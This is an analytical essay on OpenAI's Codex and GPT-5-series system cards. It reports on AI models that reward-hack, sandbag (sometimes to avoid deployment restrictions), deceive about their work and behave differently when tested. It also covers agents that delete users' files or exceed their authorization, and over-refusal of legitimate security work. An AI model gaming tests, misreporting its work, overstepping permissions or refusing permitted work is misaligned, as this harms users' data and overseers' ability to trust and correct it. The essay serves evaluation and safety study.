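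OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5 is also not enough to confirm Apollo's suspicion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more prone to reward hacking, because OpenAI mentions that METR found examples in GPT-5 but gives no rate.

METR's experiments with o3 show that reward hacking does not always come from misunderstanding the user. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

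METR considered the immediate harm small, because o3 cheated openly and its code usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried that developers might penalize only the cheating that a monitor catches, which may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A lower count of cheating attempts in a later model could then mean either less cheating or better concealment.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its ReAct agent software. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

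### Two different results on sandbagging

METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that included the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or an earlier version of it. Of these, 31 came from RE-Bench and 20 from tests of how a model might subvert oversight. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged seven of these 51 runs, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

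METR read all of the other 30 transcripts by hand. They came from fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die. The model did none of these things in ten runs of each scenario, and neither did GPT-5. But a model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of not misbehaving in any of ten runs.

Finding no sandbagging in 81 transcripts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7% by the rule of three, even if the checks missed nothing. METR had used a monitor on 789 GPT-5 runs and likewise found no clear evidence of sandbagging. It had looked only at the outputs of o3, where sandbagging might not be visible.

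METR's result and Apollo's finding of elevated sandbagging in specific tasks could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Apollo designs tests in which a model may benefit from performing badly. METR's software tasks offer no obvious benefit of that kind, so a model that sandbags only when it benefits could do its best on them. METR's check supports its estimate of the model's capabilities, but it does not show that the model would perform honestly when a high score could disadvantage it.

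### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed awareness of being evaluated about as often as GPT-5 did. OpenAI gives no figures, but Apollo Research published some for GPT-5. In 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would grade it or which behaviour would earn a reward. In 14%, it recognised specifically that the test concerned alignment.

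METR saw similar behaviour in GPT-5, which sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation it thought it was in and once correctly identified the exact task. METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to recognise its tests fairly easily too.

After improving its graders, Apollo Research found that differences between the tests explained why GPT-5 had seemed to behave better when it noticed it was being tested. OpenAI had reported in the GPT-5 card that this awareness was less common in samples where the model acted covertly. If one test is obviously about ethics and rarely tempts the model to deceive, while another resembles ordinary work and often does, the pooled results would show a link between awareness and honesty even if awareness had no effect.

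Within most individual tests, Apollo found no significant relationship between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and its behavior. In a test of covert rule violations, GPT-5 was more likely to act covertly when it showed this awareness, apparently because it reasoned more deeply about the ethical conflict in those runs. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than elsewhere. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which OpenAI published no comparable analysis.

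### How much "comparable to GPT-5" can support

The outside results for the three models leave the largest gap where the Codex card makes its main comparison:

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, average over tests by Apollo Research | 5.12% | 2.46% | "broadly comparable to GPT-5", no rate |
| False measurements reported under a strongly worded goal | 1% | 21% | no rate |
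| Runs with reward hacking detected by METR | about 1% | no rate in OpenAI's summary | 3.6% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 1h30m | 2h15m | 2h42m |

Even the baseline is uncertain, because OpenAI does not specify which GPT-5 rate it meant when it called the Codex model comparable. OpenAI first gave rates of deceptive action of roughly 4% for GPT-5 and 8% for o3. Apollo's later averages were 2.46% and 5.12%, after it had adopted a stricter definition of deception for one test. In both versions, GPT-5 deceived about half as often as o3. This suggests that comparisons between models on the same tests are more stable than the rates themselves, which is some reason to rely on Apollo's comparison.

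The word "broadly" is harder to interpret. Apollo's statistical analysis of GPT-5 used 3,110 samples. With that many independent samples, the margin of error on a 2.5% rate is about half a percentage point, so Apollo could probably have detected a rise to 3.5%. Readers cannot tell whether Apollo would still have called that rate broadly comparable.

A large change in one behaviour may also barely affect an average. Apollo's GPT-5 average covered 24 test environments. If a new model falsified task completion in 26% of runs in one environment where GPT-5 had done so in 2%, and behaved identically everywhere else, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Similarly, GPT-5's overall rate was about half of o3's, but GPT-5 falsified measurements far more often.

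Apollo's comparison is decent evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not become much more deceptive in general, because Apollo had also tested GPT-5 and OpenAI's summary includes findings that reflect badly on the new model. But the comparison is not evidence that the model was as honest as GPT-5 about finished work, which is one of the areas where Apollo found a higher rate of deception. It also cannot isolate the effect of the coding training.

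Apollo designs its tests to provoke deception, so its percentages do not estimate how often users encounter deception. In one of its examples, o3 raised a computing quota it had been ordered not to change, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. In another, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway. Such cases are useful because they show what a model may do under pressure, even if that pressure is rare.

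OpenAI used the same wording again in its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The card describes the rates of covert deception as low and comparable to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, again without figures. It does include Apollo's definition of a covert action, which is strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing information that users or developers would consider important. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal. In some cases the model reasoned that a weaker result would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment.

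OpenAI did publish scores for sabotage. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. Apollo had made that kind of argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, concluding that the model was probably not capable of catastrophic harm through scheming.

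## Deleting or overwriting users' work

A coding agent can destroy a user's work while carrying out a request that sounds harmless. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples, and names four commands that such requests can lead an agent to run. Developers routinely use all four, which run without a confirmation prompt.

| Command | Effect | What the user can lose |
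|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | deletes a folder and everything in it | any file in the folder, with no recycle bin to restore it from |
| `git clean -xfd` | deletes files and folders that Git does not track, including those the project tells Git to ignore | new source files, local settings, data |
| `git reset --hard` | returns the project's tracked files to a saved version | edits the user has not yet saved to the project's history |
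| `git push --force` | replaces a branch on a shared server with the local copy | work that colleagues have already saved there |

Suppose a developer asks Codex to clean the folder, intending it to remove leftover build files. Running `git clean -xfd` would remove them, but it would also delete a source file that the developer wrote an hour ago and hasn't yet added to Git, along with a file of local passwords that Git is set to ignore. Git has no copy of either file. An agent can avoid this by first listing what the command would delete.

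The default sandbox blocks a forced push because it needs network access, but it allows the other three commands inside the project folder, where the agent can edit files.

### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI disclosed in November 2025 that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits during a task. It did not report how much more likely, which models it studied or when it noticed the pattern.

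OpenAI's disclosure also gave no cause for this behavior. The models may have been trained mostly in environments where nobody else edited the files. In that setting, an unexpected change is probably the agent's own mistake, and undoing it is sensible. On a user's laptop, the same change may be something the user typed a minute ago. The reward for passing tests could make the problem worse, because a user's half-finished edit can break a test, and the quickest way to make the test pass again is to restore the old file.

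To address this, OpenAI had a "user model" make edits that conflicted with the agent's work during reinforcement learning, and rewarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for not reverting them. For example, the agent might be renaming a function throughout a project when the simulated user changes one file back to the old name. The agent could finish quickly by overwriting that file, but to earn the new reward as well, it would have to keep the user's edit, for instance by supporting both names for the time being.

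As OpenAI describes it, the reward is only for leaving conflicting edits in place, so an agent could earn it and still delete the wrong folder while tidying up. An agent that gave up at the first conflict would also earn it, though it would presumably miss any reward for finishing the task. OpenAI has not published how it balanced the two rewards.

### The scores for the 2025 models

OpenAI built a new test to check whether the training had worked. It measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75.

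If the score is the share of cases a model passes, the failure rate fell by about a quarter, from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 25% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1-Codex, the model that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max replaced, failed 30% of cases, so the reduction from that model was only a sixth.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the training because they compare three different models. For false claims of finished work, by contrast, OpenAI published codex-1's score before and after the relevant training. The card leaves open whether OpenAI also trained GPT-5.1-Codex with the simulated user. If OpenAI did not, that model is the nearest thing to a control, and four of the nine points came from something other than the simulated user. The other five could be partly due to the newer reasoning model on which OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

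Chance cannot be ruled out as another explanation, because OpenAI does not give the number of cases. If each model were tested on a separate set of independent cases, a rise from 0.66 to 0.75 would need about 200 cases per model to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 would need about 600. Fewer might be enough if OpenAI tested all the models on the same cases, as it probably did.

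The test deliberately gives the model something to damage, so the result does not mean that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max damaged something in a quarter of its working sessions. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes the user changes and data in the test as "adversarially injected" into the task environment. In many real sessions, the user is away doing something else and there is nothing to overwrite. If 2% of sessions contained a conflict like those in the test, and the model mishandled a quarter of them, it would cause damage in 0.5% of sessions.

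Some users could fare much worse. A developer who edits the same files as the agent might create five conflicts in one session. If each conflict had an independent 25% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. OpenAI has not published how often such conflicts occur. It also doesn't grade failures by severity, so reverting one line may count the same as erasing a whole project.

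### What users could have known earlier

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025 and published its score of 0.66 two months later, when newer models were already replacing it. In the addendum released with the model, OpenAI reported no test of destructive actions and mentioned data destruction only as a possible result of prompt injection. A developer who installed the model that autumn had no published evidence that it might overwrite unsaved work inside the project folder.

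In May, OpenAI treated data loss as a coding mistake whose damage would stay inside codex-1's cloud container, and did not measure it. This approach became harder to defend once Codex could work on users' own files, yet OpenAI never published a score for codex-1. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card includes codex-1 in its tables on malware and prompt injection but not in its table on destructive actions.

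OpenAI published no score for its general models of 2025 either, in the GPT-5 card or in the GPT-5.1 addendum, which appeared six days before the date on the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card. The addendum covers tests of forbidden content, jailbreaks and responses to images. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether coding training made the Codex models more destructive or whether the general models they were built on already had the tendency. The difference would matter to anyone who used a general model as a coding agent.

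### From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.6

OpenAI kept the test and reported it in later cards, including those of general models:

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Card that gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 |
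| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | GPT-5.6, July 2026 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI repeated the training with a simulated user, and the score rose by one point. Distinguishing a change that small from chance would take about 14,000 cases per model, on the same assumptions as before. The second round of training may have kept the behaviour from getting worse, but there is no sign that it did more than that.

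The failure rate then fell from 24% to 12% with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company again trained the model with conflicting edits, and also added instructions to Codex CLI for the model to resolve such conflicts with the user before continuing. The instructions may account for much of the improvement, since asking the user is an obvious way to resolve an ambiguous request.

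The GPT-5.6 card makes this more likely. In it, OpenAI explains that it tested and deployed earlier models, which it doesn't name, with extra prompting to keep them from overwriting things. A score that depends on such instructions reflects both the model and its software, so a developer who ran the same model in another program without those instructions might have seen more damage.

OpenAI tried to train the caution into the GPT-5.6 models so that they could work more independently without the extra prompting. Sol failed in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls Sol's score "slightly below" its predecessor's, which is fair, but Sol failed about 40% more often. Sol could still be just as careful as GPT-5.5 if OpenAI used the cautious prompting only for GPT-5.5. Luna, the smallest model, scored lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had eight months before, though perhaps under harder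 conditions.

In the same card, OpenAI added a combined score because a model could score 1 on the original measure by doing nothing. To succeed on the combined score, a model must complete a challenging task and leave the protected data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 both did this in 44% of cases, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%. Sol avoided damage in 83% of cases but finished the task correctly in only about half of those. OpenAI has published no combined score for the 2025 models, so some of their successes on the original measure may also have come from unfinished work.

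### A harder test: undoing only one's own changes

Another test shows how much the difficulty of the situation matters. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card describes long rollouts after which the agent has to undo its own changes in a workspace that users or other agents have also been changing. This is hard because Git can show which lines have changed since the last saved version but not who changed them, so the agent has to keep track of that itself.

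| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test: destructive action avoidance | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Long rollouts: user's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Long rollouts: agent's changes perfectly undone | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three on the original test but lowest on the harder one, preserving the user's work in only 8% of cases. A model can evidently learn to leave a conflicting edit alone without learning to tell its own work from the user's several hours later. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to undo its own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work, which helps explain its lead on the harder test. It still failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half of the cases.

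OpenAI chose challenging cases for this test too, so neither the 8% nor the 0.88 is a rate for everyday use. The result is still a reason not to treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 0.75 as evidence about day-long runs. OpenAI promoted that model for such runs but published no score for it on the harder test.

### File deletions in 2026

Before GPT-5.6 was released, an OpenAI employee authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), according to the July card. When the agent could not find machines with those names in one place, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat everything as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden it.

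Within days of the release, users reported losing their own files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer asked for a cleanup while running Sol in Codex's highly autonomous Ultra mode. The first agent brought in a second to review the work, and the second misread the location of his home folder and ran `rm -rf` on it. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted most of his files. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes a similar case in which Sol finished the developer Joey Kudish's task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to another agent, which started deleting his home folder. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

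On 16 July Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access without turning on the sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to change `$HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and would then delete the real home folder by mistake.

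Sottiaux did not explain how the two got mixed up. One possible cause is that a change to `$HOME` lasts only for the command session in which the agent makes it. If the agent deletes `$HOME` in a new session, intending to remove its temporary folder, it deletes the user's real folder instead.

His explanation fits Shumer's case well but may not cover every report. In it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the developer Bruno Lemos says Sol deleted his entire production database, the live data behind a running product. Lemos had also given Sol full access. A mistake about a home folder would not normally empty a database, so this may have been a separate failure.

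Users had reported similar losses before July. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user with GPT-5.4 and full access reported that on 7 March files had vanished from a project, the desktop and several other folders. Another user in the thread reported losing about 700 GB from across the drive after telling Codex to delete unneeded files in a project. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a cleanup script that wiped a drive because of one misplaced backslash. These accounts show that deletions could reach far beyond the project once a user had removed the sandbox, but they come from the users themselves and cannot show how common the problem was.

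In several of these cases, the agent or its script acted on the wrong target during a cleanup. The training with a simulated user instead addresses whether the agent respects edits it finds in the files it is working on. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 0.86 on OpenAI's test in a card dated two days before the March report. That score is compatible with the report, because good results on conflicting edits are weak evidence that a model will get a file path right.

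Published estimates of how often Sol did real damage are poor. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan puts the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's simulated internal use at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, Sol behaved destructively about six times as often as GPT-5.5, but far less often than its 17% failure rate on the test might suggest. The post is not reliable in every detail, however, as it attributes a deletion in April to Sol, before OpenAI had released the model.

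More encouragingly, the July card reports that Sol described planned deletions and reversions more openly in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier for an automated monitor to catch. OpenAI cautions that this reflects better visibility, not necessarily more destruction. But a monitor can prevent a loss only if it intervenes before the command runs, and the users in Sottiaux's account had mostly left automatic review off.

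OpenAI responded mainly by changing the software around the model. Vaughan reports that a version of Codex CLI released on 16 July recognized more forms of the forced `rm` command and gave clearer reasons when it rejected one. Later, according to Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, OpenAI made Codex check the target of any deletion command before running it and removed one way users could unintentionally enter full-access mode.

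Checks on the target should help with mistakes like the one about `$HOME`, but they would not have helped in the April case, whichever model was responsible. According to Vaughan, an agent was rewriting a project from one programming language into another, decided that the new version was complete enough, and started deleting the project. Automatic review was on, and it approved the command.

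## Refusing malware requests and other disallowed content

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Backup software may also encrypt files, often with much the same code, and the code doesn't necessarily show who will hold the key. An agent will turn away honest programmers if it refuses everything that resembles malware, but accepting every innocent-sounding request will help criminals.

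OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse harmful requests in ChatGPT, such as how to make illegal drugs. OpenAI writes in the codex-1 addendum that this training also leads them to refuse related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell the drugs. For malware, OpenAI also produced a more detailed policy and new training data.

### The malware policy for codex-1

OpenAI generated the new data with a synthetic pipeline that produced prompts, code snippets and environment configurations. The environments matter because a request to a coding agent can sound harmless on its own. For example, "fix the failing test" is usually a routine request, but in a program that secretly records passwords, it means repairing malware.

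OpenAI says it trained codex-1 to refuse certain high-risk requests and to answer others only with background or defensive information. Dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, required more judgement. OpenAI wanted the model to handle them "without excessive refusal or hedging", and used edge cases and adversarial examples to test how it distinguished acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

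OpenAI gives low-level kernel engineering as an example of legitimate work that resembles malware development. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can see and do. An antivirus developer may need code that intercepts requests to the kernel, for instance to inspect a file before it opens. A rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, can intercept the same requests to hide its own files from the user. A model that refused to write any such code would be of little use to the antivirus developer.

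Codex-1 ran in a sandbox without network access, so it could not flood a server with requests or break into one. But a user could still ask it for malware, export the code and run it elsewhere. OpenAI therefore added two monitors, one to detect attempts to obtain malware and one to flag tasks that broke its other policies. It published no accuracy figures for either monitor.

### Malware refusal scores

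OpenAI tested codex-1 on a large synthetic benchmark, which included ambiguous and dual-use prompts, and on a golden set of cases written by its own policy experts. It tested the later two models only on the golden set:

| Refusal rate | codex-1 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark | 0.97 | not reported | not reported |
| Golden set | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

The rise from 0.98 to 1 could come from a single answer. If OpenAI ran each case once, the golden set must contain at least 40 cases, because one failure in a smaller set would give a score that rounds to 0.97 or less. In a set of 40, codex-1 would have failed one case and its successors none. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 40 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 7%.

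Once GPT-5-Codex had scored a perfect 1 on the golden set, that test could also show only a decline, not an improvement. The synthetic benchmark would have been more useful for comparing the models, since it was larger and codex-1 had not saturated it. OpenAI dropped it from the GPT-5-Codex addendum without explanation.

However, OpenAI labels a higher refusal rate on this benchmark as better, even though its policy requires the model to help with many dual-use requests. It does not explain how it scored ambiguous prompts. It may have counted only the prompts that deserved a refusal, but if it also counted the ambiguous ones, some of codex-1's "failures" may have been correct responses.

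The two tests also cover only malware, and OpenAI published no score for other harmful coding tasks, such as building the website for illegal drugs. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI writes more cautiously that its existing training is "intended to" make the model refuse such tasks.

### Legitimate requests refused by mistake

A model can score 1 on a malware test by refusing every request, so a developer has to test harmless requests as well. OpenAI had done so for o3. In the o3 card, it reports not_overrefuse, the share of benign requests on sensitive topics that the model fulfils, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. o3 scored 0.84, so it wrongly refused about one in six of these requests.

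The codex-1 addendum reprints o3's scores for the 13 categories of disallowed content in that table but omits the one row on over-refusal. No later Codex document from 2025 includes that measure either. OpenAI said codex-1 should not refuse kernel engineers too often, but never published how often it refused them.

This omission matters because legitimate requests probably far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose users send 10,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are malicious. A model that refuses 98% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones would score 0.98 on a malware test. But it would refuse 98 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, so about five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

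In February 2026, OpenAI published figures for the monitor around GPT-5.3-Codex. The monitor looks for harmful actions and high-risk dual-use material. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were ones it should have caught. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests, and acknowledged that they would sometimes block low-risk use.

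Those rates describe a separate monitor on hard cases, so they cannot substitute for the missing refusal rates of the 2025 models, but they show how difficult the distinction is. When OpenAI announced a trusted access programme for security work, it warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it was calibrating the safeguards. It gives a similar warning in its current guidance for API developers, where it says it expects the safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic.

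### Safe-completions and the refusal rate

Between the releases of codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI changed how it trained its general models to handle dangerous requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change. OpenAI had trained earlier models, including o3, to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. It trained GPT-5 to answer as helpfully as possible without producing content that OpenAI's policy forbids.

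The older method left models easy to mislead. The paper's main example uses two differently worded requests for the same details of how to ignite a fireworks material from a distance. o3 answered fully when the request resembled a technical exercise and refused when the wording was blunter. GPT-5, given the technical wording, withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

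During reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues score each response for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

r = h × s

A response that severely violates policy gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Suppose a user asks for a program that spreads from one computer to another. Working code might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A one-line refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how such programs spread and how to detect them might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6.

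Safe-completion training favours a partial answer, such as an explanation, over a refusal when one is possible. A test that counts only refusals would mark that answer as a failure, so a model trained this way should lose points on it. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5, nevertheless scored 1 on the golden set.

One likely reason is that the golden set consists mostly of plainly malicious requests. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model should refuse when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if it could otherwise provide the information. OpenAI's grader may also have counted safe partial answers as refusals. A less welcome possibility is that the malware training made GPT-5-Codex quicker to refuse than its parent. The addendum doesn't mention safe-completions and describes the malware training in almost the same words as the codex-1 addendum from May, so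 readers can't use it to choose between these explanations.

The same conflict existed earlier with codex-1. OpenAI trained it to answer some requests with background or defensive information, similar to a safe-completion, but reported only how often it refused.

There is decent evidence that safe-completions work in ordinary conversation. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. It was also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when prompts were malicious. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives hard refusals the lowest score. But human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy also favoured the safe-completion model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They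 rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

On malicious prompts about illicit activity, a category that includes cybersecurity, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. The paper argues that the additional failures were probably less severe, and its graders found that safe-completion models' policy violations tended to be less harmful.

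These tests used chat prompts, but it is harder to give a safe partial answer to a request for code. A chatbot can explain a burglary method in general terms, while a program won't work without the details. A user can also split a malicious program into pieces that each look harmless, such as a function that finds files and another that encrypts them, so judging each output separately may not reveal the program's purpose. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists this tactic among the remaining risks and calls it under-studied.

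### Policy compliance in GPT-5.2-Codex

In December 2025, OpenAI dropped the golden set as well. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reported a policy compliance rate on cybersecurity requests. This measure suits safe-completions better because a response can comply with policy without being a refusal. OpenAI trained the model to be as helpful as possible on educational and security topics while refusing or "de-escalating" requests for practical help with malware, stolen credentials or attacks that chain several exploits. The test data did not overlap with the training data.

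A week earlier, in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI had published the same measure for its general models:

| Policy compliance rate | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5.1-thinking | gpt-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from real use | 0.900 | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.921 |
| Synthetic requests | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.993 | 0.939 |

GPT-5.2-Codex broke the policy much more often than its parent, gpt-5.2-thinking, although OpenAI describes it as "slightly below" that model. It did so in 7.9% of real-use cases, more than twice its parent's rate, and in 6.1% of synthetic cases, nearly nine times its parent's rate. The difference on synthetic cases is unlikely to be chance, since about 85 cases per model would be enough to make it statistically significant at the 5% level.

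OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.2-Codex outperforms gpt-5.1-thinking. It scored higher in both rows, but its lead on synthetic requests is less than one point, and confirming a lead that small would take almost 6,000 cases per model. On those requests, GPT-5.2-Codex scored slightly below even gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI left out of the Codex table.

Readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex handled malware requests better or worse than the model it replaced, because OpenAI changed the measure. It published no compliance rate for any earlier Codex model and no golden-set score for GPT-5.2-Codex. The new model's 0.939 on synthetic requests is also not comparable with codex-1's 0.97, because the earlier benchmark covered only malware and counted refusals.

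According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, these tests combine chats with agent sessions and range from legitimate requests to forbidden ones. Some are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and OpenAI selects difficult and ambiguous examples. The card also says that GPT-5.3-Codex should fully help with low-risk dual-use requests, give a safe-completion for high-risk ones, and refuse or safely redirect requests for unauthorized attacks on other people's systems.

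A compliance rate may not measure over-refusal, even if the test includes benign requests, because refusing a harmless request doesn't necessarily break a rule about harmful output. OpenAI treats helpfulness separately and gives no numbers for it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reports a "minimal regression" in helpfulness on benign security requests and a small drop on high-risk dual-use ones. Some drop is expected if the model withholds more of what the policy forbids. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reports better compliance than GPT-5.2-Codex and more help on legitimate requests.

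In the same card, gpt-5.2-thinking refused or gave a safe-completion in 30% of cases on multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, while its coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, did so in 0.1%. That doesn't mean GPT-5.2-Codex would help with any biological request. OpenAI lists "GPT-5.1-codex" at 6% on the same questions, but reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which may be the same model, refused every prompt in a different test that asked for long answers about biological threats.

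### Disallowed content in conversation

All the Codex documents also include tests of ordinary conversation, covering subjects such as hate, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI considers these less relevant to coding models, but they allow the most direct comparison between a Codex model and its parent. The table counts the categories in which each Codex model scored higher, the same or lower on not_unsafe:

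| Codex model | Compared with | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | o3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5-Codex | gpt-5-thinking | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | gpt-5.1-thinking | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | gpt-5.2-thinking | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Coding training did not consistently strengthen or weaken refusals, since the direction of the difference changes from one model to the next. OpenAI published the first three comparisons itself, but it compared GPT-5.2-Codex only with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last row therefore combines results from the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum and the GPT-5.2 card.

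codex-1 never scored higher than o3, but it had little chance to. o3 had a perfect score in 11 of the 13 categories, where codex-1 could only match it or fall short. The largest gap was in one of the two categories for personal data, where OpenAI reports 0.96 for codex-1 and 1 for o3. On hate the scores were 0.97 and 1.

For GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI switched to the harder Production Benchmarks. Compared with gpt-5-thinking, the model improved most on non-violent illicit requests (0.858 against 0.79) and declined most on harassment (0.719 against 0.755) and instructions for self-harm (0.919 against 0.955).

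OpenAI also claims that GPT-5-Codex outperforms o3 on all baseline safety tests, but its own results show o3 ahead on two of them. On sexual content involving minors, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.945 and o3 scored 0.957. On jailbreak prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate, which are in the same section, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.993 and o3 scored 0.995. Both gaps are small and could be chance. GPT-5-Codex scored higher than o3 in the other ten content categories, by as much as 0.18 on threatening hate.

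### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the mental health score

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than gpt-5.1-thinking in most categories. OpenAI reports scores of 0.829 versus 0.747 on harassment and 0.972 versus 0.895 on erotic content. If the two models were equally safe and the categories were independent, the chance of a result this lopsided in the 11 categories where they differed would be about 1%.

Part of the Codex model's advantage comes from a weak baseline, gpt-5.1-thinking. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI acknowledges "light regressions" from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5.1-thinking on harassment, hate and sexual content. Compared with gpt-5-thinking, which scored 0.815 on harassment and 0.883 on hate, the Codex model's lead falls from 8.2 points to 1.4 on harassment and from 5 points to 0.6 on hate.

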